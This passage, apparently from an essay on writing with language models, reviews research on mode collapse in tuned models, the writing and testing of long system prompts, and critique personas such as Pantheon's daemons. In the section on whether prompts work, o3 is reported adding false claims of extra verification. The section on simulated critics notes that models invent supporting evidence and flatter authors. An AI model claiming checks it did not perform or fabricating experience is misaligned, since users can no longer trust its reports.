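Those sums hold only if the continuations differ. If all eight have the keeper wake from a dream, the writer gains nothing by choosing among them. Mode collapse is harmful in practice because it makes continuations alike in this way. *Generative AI mode collapse*, another page on Gwern's site, describes it as a side effect of training on human preferences that cripples creative writing.

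*The Compleat Cybornaut* adds that a tuned model's output changes little after a prompt edit that would lead a base model to write something new, so the writer's edits also achieve less. Base models sometimes start to repeat themselves too, late in a long dialogue.

West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at two sizes, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, with a mild preference for 7. The tuned models' answers were around ten times further from uniform, and Meta's tuned version answered 7 most of the time. The models also played hide and seek, hiding from an opponent that knew how likely they were to choose each hiding place. An ideal player wins about 85 per cent of rounds. The larger base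 model won 76 per cent and Meta's tuned version won 31 per cent.

The poetry test is closer to what a writer does. The larger base model and two tuned versions wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs and judged them on originality, pleasantness or preference. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on all four subjects, the most preferred on one, and the most pleasant on none. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. Companies tune models towards what raters prefer, which may partly explain why tuned models are less original. Each model wrote only five poems per subject, so the result is suggestive at best.

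*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models and found much less variety than among human writers. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), which uses the same test, explains the scoring. The model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, a classifier groups equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family.

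The loss of variety seems to come from tuning rather than from size alone. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models produced a wider range of meanings than smaller ones, but after tuning they produced a narrower range. Variety also fell as the researchers used more tuning examples and as the models fitted them more closely. A writer who switches to a larger chatbot can therefore expect continuations that are better but more alike.

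Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through successive stages of training, and had each version answer every prompt 16 times on 15 kinds of task. Of the two main tuned versions, the one that reasons before it answers kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning, and the one that answers directly kept 34 per cent. The reasoning version's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content, so a writer who skims them may overestimate how much choice she has.

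The 
training stage that most reduced variety depended on the training data. The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it learned from examples written by only two other models. The direct version then trained on examples from more sources and regained some variety, but lost it again when trained on preferences. A third line of models skipped both stages and went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning, where a program rewards the output. These models kept 93 per cent of their variety on average, but were much less reliable at mathematics and at following instructions.

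For stories, the researchers also calculated the effective number of distinct outputs among the 16, which was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the tuned models. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers give a rough estimate of how much information a choice could carry, which is 2.8 bits before tuning and 1.4 after. By this measure, tuning halves the steering available from each choice. The study may understate the loss, because it ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, while the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

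The same stories provide the best evidence against base models. A language model judge preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of pairs. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and that the tuned stories vary a quarter as much as the base ones. A win rate of 97 per cent then means that the average tuned story is better than the average base story by about 1.9 of the base model's standard deviations. A perfect judge would have to read about 24 base stories to find one as good as the average tuned story. A writer who chose the best of ten base stories would usually end up with a worse story than the first one the tuned model wrote.

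There are reasons to discount this result. The judge was a tuned model, so its ratings may be biased toward similar models, whereas the human readers in West and Potts's study always chose the base model as the most original. The base model in this test was also small. And the test compared whole stories, while someone who chooses paragraph by paragraph applies far more selection to the same amount of text. Still, I know of no reason to think that curation always closes such a wide gap, and the 2023 case for base models gave too little weight to how much the average output of tuned models could improve.

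Raising the temperature is of limited help. *The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that people who used GPT-4 in Loom settled on temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, because lower settings gave nearly the same text every time and higher ones gave incoherent text. Asking for several answers in one reply works better, since the model can then avoid what it has already written. In West and Potts's experiment, models asked for ten numbers at once spread them much more evenly, though the tuned ones avoided repeats more than a truly random process would. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that this approach increases variety, but not to the base model's level. A writer will therefore probably get more varied options from a list of eight one-line directions for the next scene than from eight separate attempts at the scene.

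### Base models available in 2026

*The Compleat Cybornaut* predicted in 2023 that companies would release fewer of their best base models, but that open ones would remain plentiful. Open base models are still easy to find. The European Open Source AI Index's August 2026 update lists the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2 and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. Arcee released the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large early in 2026. VentureBeat reported that the company also published Trinity-Large-TrueBase, a version saved before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

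A model's size limits who can run it. At four bits per parameter, Trinity's weights alone take up about 200 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The instructions for socketteer's *loom* use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which needs only about 5 gigabytes and runs on a Mac.

Anyone who chooses an open base model also gives up some ability. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, judged that Trinity roughly matched GLM-4.5, an older open model, when Kimi K2.5 was setting a new standard for them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found even the best open models falling further behind the American frontier. This matters a good deal for technical work, though it may matter little to a writer who wants surprising sentences.

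### Where variety helps and where it hurts

Variation does less harm in fiction than in a technical paper, and the difference grows with length because a paper's errors accumulate. If each paragraph the author keeps has a 2 per cent chance of containing a false claim she missed, a 40-paragraph paper has a 55 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Creative writing is not uniformly forgiving, however. *The Compleat Cybornaut* notes that the models of 2023 handled poetry poorly, mostly producing predictable rhymes.

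Variety is also useful when a question has a right answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base Olmo model was right in 56 per cent of single attempts, against 93 per cent for the tuned version that reasons first. But when the base model made 16 attempts at each problem, it solved at least 94 per cent of the problems at least once. Someone who can check answers quickly can therefore get a lot out of an unreliable model. Taking the most common answer among the 16 also raised the base model's score by 24 percentage points, but the tuned model's by only 0.4.

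How much the lost variety matters also depends on the task. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the loss came from a narrower range of correct solutions. The rest came from the model making fewer mistakes, so a programmer would hardly miss the lost variety. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety, and the missing answers may include views that a thoughtful person would want to consider.

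The ease of spotting mistakes is therefore a better guide to when this method is useful than whether the writing is fiction. Running a program usually reveals whether it fails, but a subtle flaw in an argument about AI safety may go unnoticed through several readings. *The Compleat Cybornaut* also describes technical alignment research as unforgiving, because there are probably few ways to design an AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend. It says there is more room for variety in the stages around the central idea, such as surveying methods or planning an experiment, where a researcher can consider ten suggestions and lose only a few minutes if nine are bad.

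## How megaprompts are written and revised

A writer gives the model far more direction by typing a page herself than by choosing among its continuations. If the model keeps offering her the same scene in every continuation, a long prompt is an obvious thing to try, provided the model acts on what she writes.

The usual name for such a text, "megaprompt", comes from popular prompt-writing advice of about 2023. *Cyborgism* doesn't use the term. The name refers to the text's length, which ranges from a few hundred words to many thousands. Most people put a megaprompt in the system prompt, but they can also paste it into the first message of a chat.

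Chatbots already come with a megaprompt. In a comment on Croissanthology's *Do you even have a system prompt?* (2025), a LessWrong post where readers shared their prompts, one Claude user put Anthropic's instructions at 1,700 words and the definitions of Claude's tools at another 16,000. In *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), Breunig found repeated reminders not to search for things the model already knows, and thought that parts of the text read like "hotfixes", hasty repairs to faults discovered in use. The programmer Simon Willison compares such prompts to warning signs, which hint at past mistakes. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), he treats the text as a list of things the model used to do before Anthropic told it to stop. Private megaprompts often grow in the same way, as their writers add instructions to correct faults.

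### The parts of a megaprompt

Most megaprompts combine several of the following seven kinds of material. The examples are invented, for the writer of the lighthouse story.

| Part | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You edited sea stories for a small press for thirty years." | Bring out a character with the right knowledge and manner |
| Facts about the user | "I have published two novels and know nothing about boats." | Pitch answers at the right level |
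| Rules of style | "Short sentences. British spelling." | Fix the form of the text |
| Bans | "No dreams. Never compare grief to fog." | Suppress the model's habits |
| Examples | Two pages of her last novel | Convey a manner that she can't easily describe |
| Reference texts | A lightkeeper's manual, a chronology of the plot | Supply facts the model lacks |
| Procedure | "List three weaknesses before you suggest a change." | Fix the order of work |

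The real prompts shared under Croissanthology's post are less tidy. Ozzie Gooen, who runs a forecasting research institute, included his research interests, time zone and keyboard layout. Another user asked for a partner who sees the world like the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and writes as if two standard deviations cleverer than usual. A third wanted New Zealand spelling and slang.

Examples can also show a model what to avoid. One user gave Claude a couple of examples of phrases it overuses, "the key insight" and "fascinating", and found that it dropped other mannerisms too. In the same thread, Gwern described a more systematic version, which he calls "anti-examples". The writer has a chatbot edit a passage, then reverses the edit, presenting the chatbot's version as the mistake and the original as the correction. This should pick up mannerisms the writer has never consciously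 noticed.

Some of a model's habits persist even when the prompt forbids them. A writer called Yuxi on the Wired, who wanted OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to stop summarising, required the first and last sections of every reply to be exactly two words and an ellipsis. Apparently this was so the model could still write an introduction and conclusion, but with almost nothing in them.

Procedures can turn a prompt into something like a small program. One user made "rsrch" a command for Claude to write a research plan with its hypotheses and every search it intends to run, wait for permission, and then make at least ten tool calls. Another command, "thnk", requires at least 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The user reported that both worked well, though the amount of reasoning varied wildly. A third, "ghghgh", means that the last reply ignored the instructions and Claude should try again, so the user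 evidently expected the prompt to fail quite often.

### Rules, rare words, notes and scripts

People put very different things in their megaprompts. Gwern Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* contains the prompts he made in late 2025 for Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They have hardly any persona. They identify the user, and the Claude version adds that he is an expert, but nearly everything else is a rule. The model must label doubtful claims with one of a fixed set of words, from "unlikely" to "almost certain", and cite sources by surname and year. A section on fiction lifts the general requirement to be brief. The Claude version also requires the model, when writing poetry, to mark each line's syllables and stresses in hidden comments. It ranks the rules for when they conflict, with accuracy above concision and concision above elegance.

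The prompts differ partly because each product has a different length limit. ChatGPT's general instructions box holds 1,500 characters, so Branwen had to leave out much of what he wanted to include. Nottingham, a blogger who adapted Croissanthology's prompt, notes that ChatGPT allows 8,000 characters if the user sets up a project folder. Claude's limit is so high that few people will reach it.

The LessWrong user niplav's prompt includes a "warmup soup" of more than thirty terms, among them "heteroskedastic", "piezoelectricity", "garden path sentences" and the names of Buddhist meditative states, followed by a string of web links. Croissanthology, who calls it a semantic soup, explains that no short phrase specifies the kind of text niplav wants, so the soup approximates it with words that rarely occur together elsewhere. Each rare word shifts the odds of getting such text more than an ordinary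 sentence would. Niplav had not tested the soup rigorously, and argued only that it ought to help if a chatbot still behaves somewhat like a base model.

That argument fits base models better than chatbots. In a base model's context, the soup is evidence about who is writing, but in a chatbot's system prompt it sits beside a description of niplav. There it is evidence about the user, whom the Assistant may answer in its ordinary voice. A bare list of terms also looks more like a glossary than like anything niplav would write. The soup may well steer answers towards niplav's interests without changing how they sound. Because niplav had asked Claude to open any link in the chat, the prompt then needed an exception for the links in the soup.

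Another user in the thread let the model write most of the prompt. The prompt begins with ordinary requests, such as asking several questions at once and marking doubtful claims. It then lets Claude leave notes for later conversations, which the user adds to the prompt. By mid-2025 these notes came to 24,000 words. Some describe the user's taste for systematic analysis. Others record commitments about what Claude would refuse to do, a weakness of a financial ratio, and advice on picture puzzles. The user paid the normal $20 a month for Claude. They estimated that through the API, Anthropic's interface for programmers, each message would cost about 20 cents with the mid-sized model and 90 cents with the largest. Those costs would fall to roughly a quarter if Anthropic's servers stored the repeated text.

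The same prompt describes an email tool that doesn't exist. When the user wants an answer in someone else's voice, Claude drafts a question, "emails" it to that person and then writes the person's reply. This way, the user gets some of a base model's range from a tuned model without asking the Assistant to pretend to be anyone.

The user posted a selection of the notes. One, which appears twice, suggests that the simplest explanation for Claude's talk of subjective experience may be that it has some. What the model wrote earlier becomes evidence about who is speaking, so a note like this makes the same theme more likely in the next conversation, which may then produce another note. Kees and janus wanted only the human to steer, but here the model wrote most of the standing text, and the user said after posting the notes that they had not read them much in a while.

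A prompt can also set up an entire world. WorldSim, which Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research showed in spring 2024, makes Claude 3 behave like a computer terminal running a simulation of the universe. In the copy saved in *Claude worldsim (sysprompt)* (eggsyntax, 2024), the instructions take up only 39 words. They put the assistant "in a CLI mood" (CLI stands for command-line interface) and declare capital letters, punctuation and meaning optional. The rest, several hundred words, is a scripted session in which a user moves through folders, gains administrator access and starts a program called world_sim.exe. A menu offers commands to create, destroy, evolve and query things. The user creates a universe, and the script stops where the next command would go.

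Malhotra explains the design in Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024). Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic had published, described the assistant in the third person. He copied that form to set the assistant aside and reach what he regards as the simulator behind it. The terminal gives the model a strict format to continue. Malhotra had not planned the script's plot. Claude opened the folder named after Anthropic, where the program appeared, and he saved the conversation so that others would start with the same commands. His Loom-style interface for the terminal let him go back a step after a refusal or keep a promising session. WorldSim's megaprompt is therefore a branch he selected, and every later session opens with it.

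The script controls the form of the output much more than its content. In his demonstration, Malhotra asked for Twitter without saying when it should appear. Claude created it at the same time as the universe, so the site stood empty for 4.5 billion years before the first tweet. Malhotra warned his audience not to trust the numbers. The demonstration inspired WebSim, in which a user types an invented web address and Claude 3 generates the page.

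### One revision cycle

Few people revise a megaprompt methodically. Branwen complains that people usually copy nice-sounding lines from others' prompts and hope they work. His own attempt is informal, but it shows the steps involved.

Branwen began by asking Gemini 3 to write a system prompt that would also suit fiction. He tested it on one fixed task, a very short story called "How My Aunt Became Ming the Merciless", after the villain of the Flash Gordon serials. The first few versions had what he recognised as a chatbot's mannerism. The aunt's transformation was "not biological; it was geological", and her walk had no stride and no sway, "just a linear translation across the linoleum". He changed the prompt to ban both patterns and tell the model to describe what is present instead of what is absent, then had it write the story again.

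The final Gemini story has neither pattern, but the images survive. The aunt's warmth had "calcified" in an early version, and in the last one her amygdala calcifies. She still "translated across the linoleum". The ban changed the story's grammar but left its imagery mostly the same, so a writer who objected to the story's coldness would need a different change, perhaps adding a page of prose she admires to the prompt.

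The bans did not fit in the shortened GPT-5 prompt, and Branwen found that the mannerisms persisted in GPT-5's ordinary output. He had to criticise drafts and use more advanced prompts to get a story he considered half-decent. The last sentence of that story still has the narrator cover his ears "not because it helped, but because" it let him pretend. Claude wrote the story that Branwen judged probably the most acceptable, without any feedback.

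That can't be credited to the Claude prompt, because Branwen had also told Claude to brainstorm, rate its ideas and revise line by line. The models therefore differed in their live instructions as well as their system prompts. He published no story written without a system prompt for comparison. His verdict on the prompts is suitably weak: "they don't not seem to work". He was mainly checking for obvious damage, and wished he had a better benchmark.

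A single retest can easily mislead the writer, because output varies by chance. If a mannerism appears in 30 per cent of stories and her new rule does nothing, the next story will still be free of it 70 per cent of the time. Eight stories in a row would be free of it by chance only about 6 per cent of the time (0.7^8). She should also change one rule at a time, because if she changes five and the result improves, she won't know which to keep. And she needs to test her rules on a second story title, because a rule that suits the Aunt Ming story may spoil others.

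tjltjl, in *Is your LLM system a tool or toy?*, turns this into three questions. Can the user rerun old inputs after changing the prompt, switch easily between the old version and the new one, and run each input several times to count the successes? A system that fails any of these is a toy by this standard, which makes nearly every megaprompt in an ordinary chat window a toy. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, in advice of December 2024 that Willison collected, recommends starting at the other end, by writing the tests and then looking for a system prompt that passes them.

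The tests also have to be hard enough for the prompt to fail sometimes. Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'* describes an automatic system in which GPT-4o-mini proposed revisions to Claude's prompts. Claude already solved all ten practice problems, so GPT-4o-mini had no errors to examine. It was still instructed to find faults, so it invented some, such as vagueness, and wrote longer and longer prompts that improved nothing. A person who asks a chatbot to criticise her megaprompt without showing it any bad output risks the same result.

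Prompt length is also worth testing. Croissanthology starts with a long list of everything that seems desirable and later deletes the repeats. Another user had ChatGPT compress someone else's 1,500-word prompt from about 2,000 tokens to 350 and thought the results were reasonably similar. A reader who then tried the short version for an hour felt it had definitely lost something. Neither reported a blind comparison.

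### The dispute over whether they work

Croissanthology urges readers to spend five minutes describing as precisely as possible how they want a model to behave, then paste the text in and revise it. They can also add an outline of their life plans, samples of their writing or a list of terms they have coined, because "in general, the more information you stick into the prompt, the better". Croissanthology adds that people who find current models limited may lack skill at prompting.

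A sceptic replied that system prompts were of little use, but conceded that this view was mostly prejudice with a little experimentation behind it. A system prompt can change tone and format well, but the sceptic didn't much care about those. It can also supply facts about the user, but the sceptic argued that most requests have nothing to do with the user's life, that a model can often infer someone's expertise from how they phrase a question, and that anything else can go into the question itself. The sceptic thought system prompts failed to improve the quality of answers, because a model told to double-check everything or to reason like a brilliant person only appears to do so.

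To support this, the sceptic tried a well-regarded prompt on o3 with some mathematical tasks. The prompt included instructions to use "ultra-deep thinking" and at least twice the usual number of verification methods, "triple-verify everything", and finish by reconsidering from scratch. The answers did not improve, and merely gained false claims of more thorough checking.

The sceptic's explanation was that reasoning models have learned how to reason through reinforcement learning and mostly ignore a user's suggestions about it. A simpler explanation is that the model can easily write that it has verified everything, and the user can't see whether it did. The "rsrch" command is better designed in this respect because it asks for ten tool calls, which anyone can count. The test involved one model, one prompt and an unstated number of problems, so it shows that such a prompt can fail but not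 how often.

Others in the thread had similar trouble. A programmer who had written rules for coding agents found that the agents could repeat his goals back to him but didn't seem to use them. He objected to hearing this described as a lack of skill, and argued that if only the top 1 per cent of users can benefit from a technique, its defenders should admit that. Another commenter worried that giving a model more information about its user makes it better at telling them what they want to hear.

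The defenders mostly offered impressions. One used a prompt of a few words, asking the model to do the task "like gwern", and felt as if the model had gained 20 IQ points. Impressions of intelligence are poor evidence here. In a passage that Willison quotes, Thane Ruthenis argues that a more appealing personality easily inflates them. Ruthenis found an AI research tool's summaries intelligent and dense until the effect wore off. Everyone agrees that prompts change tone, so users could still report enthusiastically on a prompt that changed nothing else.

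Two reports offer slightly more evidence. One user asked Claude to engage directly with complex ideas and to cut down on caveats and reassurance, then saw those terms come up in the model's written reasoning, particularly on controversial subjects, so the instruction affected more than the wording of the reply. Another reader gave Claude Opus 4, with no system instructions, a task shared by the owner of the 24,000 words of notes. The reader judged the owner's original result much stronger and credited the directions on quantitative analysis, but this was a single comparison by someone who knew which answer was which. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who has Claude draft a prompt for each of his projects, wrote that he didn't know whether his prompts helped. The controlled tests of expert personas and of longer prompts are a better guide than anything in the thread.

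### Prompts that backfire

A blogger once complained to Branwen that the Claude 4 models couldn't do the simplest copyediting. Branwen doubted this, investigated, and found that the blogger had pasted in an old system prompt written for ChatGPT, which was making Claude say almost nothing. Borrowing a prompt is risky because its rules may correct faults that the new model doesn't have. Rules also go out of date when the user stays with one company, which is presumably why Anthropic revises its published prompts from one model to the next, as Willison has found.

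A model can also apply a rule where it makes no sense. One commenter's system prompt seemed to have no effect on ChatGPT, but the commenter found that Claude followed it far too heavily. When asked to retell the biblical story of Balaam, Claude added that the talking donkey was hard to believe from a rationalist's point of view, but raised no such doubts about God, the angels or the curses. The commenter decided to delete the prompt, and Croissanthology replied that one could always adjust the wording until such errors stopped.

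Adjusting the wording is harder when changing one trait also changes others. The user with the 24,000 words of notes had found no way to reduce Claude's flattery without also bringing out an "edgy" persona, which seemed to write worse code and give less accurate probabilities. According to the persona selection model, this happens because a demand for bluntness makes Claude more likely to take on a blunt character, including that character's other traits.

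The writer's own standards may also shift. Nottingham talked to her version of Croissanthology's prompt five to ten times a day. It used many technical metaphors, and she soon did too. Another writer told her that some of hers were hard to follow, but she decided she was happy with this. Someone in her position will stop hearing the metaphors as a fault, and so won't revise the prompt to remove them.

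### Making the author specify

*Being a Long Prompter*, a May 2026 essay from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, defends long prompts with an argument that doesn't depend on personas. If the software a model produces gets longer while the prompt stays the same length, the model must be supplying the additional details. Someone who asks for a map of satellites in one sentence has left the design to the model, so they have no right to complain that it is ugly. The essay argues that people who write short prompts leave out things they were too lazy to write down or didn't yet know they cared about, although those who prefer short prompts say they omit only what they don't care about.

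The essay sorts the contents of a prompt into three groups. Core requirements are the decisions the author has made, and should be as detailed as possible. Background explains why the author wants the thing, so that the model is more likely to guess well about anything the requirements don't cover. Implementation details may be unnecessary but rarely do harm, and an author who tries to cut them is likely to cut requirements and background too. Typing encourages such cutting, so the essay recommends dictation.

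In the essay's example, the author dictates a request about a program that finds subtitles in video. The program treats two frames as showing the same subtitle only if the text occupies nearly the same area in both, so it splits up subtitles that appear one letter at a time. The author explains how to change the first step, so that the later frame can contain more text but never less, and then how to change the last step. He has forgotten the steps in between, and asks the agent to work them out in the same way and write a guide before changing any code. Such guides usually run to more than 500 lines, and he revises them until they match what he wants. An agent then does the programming, generally needing little correction.

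This is a good, if limited, reply to the sceptic, because a clear requirement is useful whether or not a prompt can make a model cleverer. Branwen had a similar experience with a style guide he was drafting for language models. He had not yet used it to write anything, but he said in the LessWrong thread that drafting it had already clarified parts of his house style that he had never thought about. Authors get this benefit from specifying what they want, whatever the model does with it, and mostly lose it if a chatbot writes the prompt.

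The essay's workflow is closer to commissioning work from an agent than to cyborgism, because the person makes nearly all the decisions before the work starts. A novelist often can't say what she wants from a chapter until she has seen several versions go wrong. She can discover her requirements by reading Loom's eight continuations, then write those requirements into the prompt.

Difficult work does not always need a long specification. Willison reports advice to limit extra context for o1 and o3 and to try without examples first. In August 2026, he highlighted the prompts Anthropic researchers had used to steer Claude Mythos to mathematical flaws in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, and in a weakened version of the cipher AES. The prompts were brief, impatient and full of spelling mistakes. In one, a researcher complained that models tend to think the problem is impossible "so they don't try".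 Claude could draw on the published mathematics without a briefing, but it lacked persistence, so the researchers sent successive messages urging it to continue.

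## Personas that question the writer

The researchers who probed HAWK kept a model working by sending it a series of short messages. Pantheon reverses these roles by having a model, in various personas, send a person questions and comments as she writes, which are meant to keep her thinking. Kees and Vanhanen released the tool in July 2024 as part of the cyborgism project. *Pantheon Interface* calls the personas daemons, after the spirits of Greek mythology and the computer programs that run in the background.

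### How Pantheon works

Suppose a woman is deciding whether her town should close its high street to cars. She submits "The next town closed its high street two years ago", then "Its shops did better afterwards", then "So we should close ours". Each line becomes a separate thought in a chain. Kees and Vanhanen advise users to keep each thought short, treat the chain like a diary and carry on without waiting for a reply.

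Once the woman has written at least two thoughts, the software picks a daemon at random to comment on one of them. A daemon consists of a system prompt, which describes the persona much as a megaprompt does, and a list of further prompts that form one side of a conversation with a chatbot. Placeholders mark where the software inserts the thought in question and the thoughts before it. The software sends the prompts one at a time, and the model answers each. She sees only the last answer unless she clicks on it to read the rest.

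The default daemons use a method called babble and prune. The model lists many possible comments in response to the first prompt, then narrows them down to one over later prompts. Each prompt needs its own request to the model, so a daemon with more prompts is slower. Kees and Vanhanen estimate very roughly that continuous use costs $1 an hour.

The woman can rewrite a daemon's prompts, switch it off or summon it by name. She can also branch the chain at an earlier thought, as in Loom.

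Kees and Vanhanen had hoped to use base models more. They found prompts that gave base models interesting personalities, but the models produced nonsense when given a user's text, which looked nothing like the prompt. The daemons therefore run on a tuned model, and the pruning prompts favour surprising comments to counter mode collapse. One user thought many of the discarded comments were better than the final ones, because people brainstorming often need the obvious follow-up question. One of the developers replied that they had the same problem.

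### What stays out of a daemon's context

A daemon receives the woman's thoughts up to and including the one it comments on, but not the other daemons' comments or its own. This was partly a limitation of the software, since Kees and Vanhanen were looking for a way to give each daemon its own past comments.

The limitation has benefits. A model that reads its own earlier text can repeat and amplify a theme, as may have happened in the notes that one user let Claude write. In Pantheon that can happen only if the woman takes up the theme in her own thoughts. The daemons also can't directly influence one another. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, who together judged whether some evidence supported a claim. The first to speak tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured.

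The main drawback is repetition, because a daemon has no record of what it asked five minutes ago. It also can't follow up properly. If a daemon asks where deliveries would go and the woman types "Round the back", the next daemon receives those three words without the question, so she has to write "Deliveries could go round the back" instead. The daemons may also be less accurate. On one of Ji's test sets, the panel was right 83.6 per cent of the time when its members had the full record of the previous round, and 78.8 per cent when they did not.

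Pantheon is an odd case under the 2023 criterion that only the human should steer. The person writes all the words in the chain, but a persona's question about delivery vans turns her attention to vans. Her protection is that she can easily ignore the question. An ignored comment never enters the context, so it doesn't influence later comments.

### One claim, three critics

How useful a daemon is depends heavily on its instructions. Here are three invented critics of the claim "The next town's shops did better after it closed its high street to cars, so we should close ours."

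| Critic | Instruction | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Look for another cause of the same result | "Did shops also do better that year in towns that kept their cars?" |
| Florist on the high street | Describe one ordinary working day | "Where does my van unload at six in the morning?" |
| Copy editor | Query the vaguest word | "Does 'better' mean more visitors, more sales or fewer empty shops?" |

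The writer has to find figures to answer the statistician's question. The florist brings up someone the argument left out, and the editor makes the writer decide what she meant. A job title alone would probably do less, because tuned models readily take on a job while remaining the Assistant.

All three critics accept that the next town's shops did better. If the writer heard this from a councillor who supports the scheme, it may be the weakest part of her argument, and nobody has asked about it.

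### Other simulated readers

The designer Maggie Appleton had earlier sketched daemons for a writing program. One plays devil's advocate, another encourages the writer, and others condense her ideas, find evidence or elaborate on thin points. A daemon might highlight a sentence and ask the writer to defend it, and the suggestion fades if she ignores it. Several of the daemons supply material as well as questions, so they do some of the work that Pantheon leaves to the person. *FeedQUAC* (2025) describes a feedback tool with eight ready-made personas, including a mentor, a cheerleader and a grumpy critic.

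Janus's simulated forum threads were rougher than Pantheon. The base model wrote each reply with the earlier ones in its context, so the simulated readers could argue with one another, which Pantheon's daemons cannot do. But one foolish reply made further foolish replies more likely.

In *Virtual Comments*, Gwern proposes simulating real people as critics. He thinks a chatbot asked to criticise an essay tends to flatter the author or state the obvious. LessWrong's regular writers are well represented in training data, so using their names in the prompt might produce sharper criticism. In his design, the model writes a comment under a member's name and then predicts the score readers would give it. The software discards comments with low predicted scores, and the rest disappear when the author publishes.

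Gwern himself describes a serious flaw in the scoring. Comments that score well on LessWrong often contain strong evidence, so a model aiming for a high score is likely to invent some. For example, the simulated Gwern might respond to a post suggesting a new technique by saying he had tried it over a hundred times without success, when the real Gwern may never have heard of it. LessWrong's developers built a version of virtual comments but never released it, and one of them remembered the results as sometimes interesting but never great.

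Questions are less affected by this problem. A critic who knows nothing can still usefully ask "Has anyone tried this?", but the claim "I tried this and it failed" is harmful unless it is true.

### Do questions help more than answers?

The most direct test, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), dates from before most people had much experience of chatbots. In it, about 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's verdict with an explanation, some received the same kind of help framed as a question, and some received no help. For the high street claim, an explanation might state that one town's experience doesn't prove the cause, while a question might be "If shops did better after the closure, does it follow that the closure was the reason?" People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements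 than either of the other groups. They also had a stronger wish to check the information elsewhere, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

Spotting a flaw in someone else's short statement is a much smaller task than developing an argument, and later studies of longer tasks have found less benefit. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested "provocations", short critiques attached to an AI's suggestions. Twenty-four people drew up shortlists of charities or films with an AI's help, and half of them saw provocations. Participants' interviews and remarks during the task showed signs that provocations prompted critical thinking. But the study found no significant effect on the variety of the shortlists, how often people reflected aloud, or overall scores for reflection and trust.

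On one question, people who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong, the opposite of the intended effect. They averaged 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1 for the others. They also rated the system as providing more security. With so many questions and so few people, this could be chance, but it is also plausible that when criticism is built in, users may feel that someone has already done the checking.

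Teachers have a particular reason to prefer questions, because ready answers can deprive students of practice in reasoning. For *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called MAIKE that analyses a student's essay, picks a weakness and asks about it without ever supplying text. They compared it with a simpler chatbot in a study of 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland. Students who used MAIKE devoted 56 per cent of their messages to the ideas in their essays, against 44 per cent in the other group, though the evidence for a real difference was weak after correction for multiple comparisons. Their essays were no more likely to improve, with scores rising for 12 of 30 students who used MAIKE and 13 of 32 who used the simpler chatbot.

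The simpler chatbot had also been told not to give answers, so the study compared two ways of asking questions. Students using MAIKE tended to gain more if they more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantive edit, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 for the other chatbot. This was one of 13 measures that Favero and colleagues explored, so the result needs repeating, but it makes sense that a good question does little for an essay until the writer revises it.

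*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review that argues for interfaces with several personas, reports a study by Xi and colleagues with 94 participants. In that study, according to the review, university students who used a questioning chatbot had higher project scores and showed more reflective thinking.

Users who can switch daemons off will also be tempted to drop the critical ones, which can be irritating. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a model. One version had no special instructions, and the others were told to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate study, 198 other people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the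 wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, but good criticism can do little to improve a simple email, and another model did the grading.

### Several personas, one model

The high street example suggests a deeper objection. Critics that run on one model may all miss the same flaw, however different they sound. How much a second critic adds depends on how far its mistakes coincide with the first's. If each misses a flaw with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

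P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose each of two critics misses a flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 9 per cent of the time. If their misses always coincide, both miss it 30 per cent of the time, and the second critic catches nothing that the first misses.

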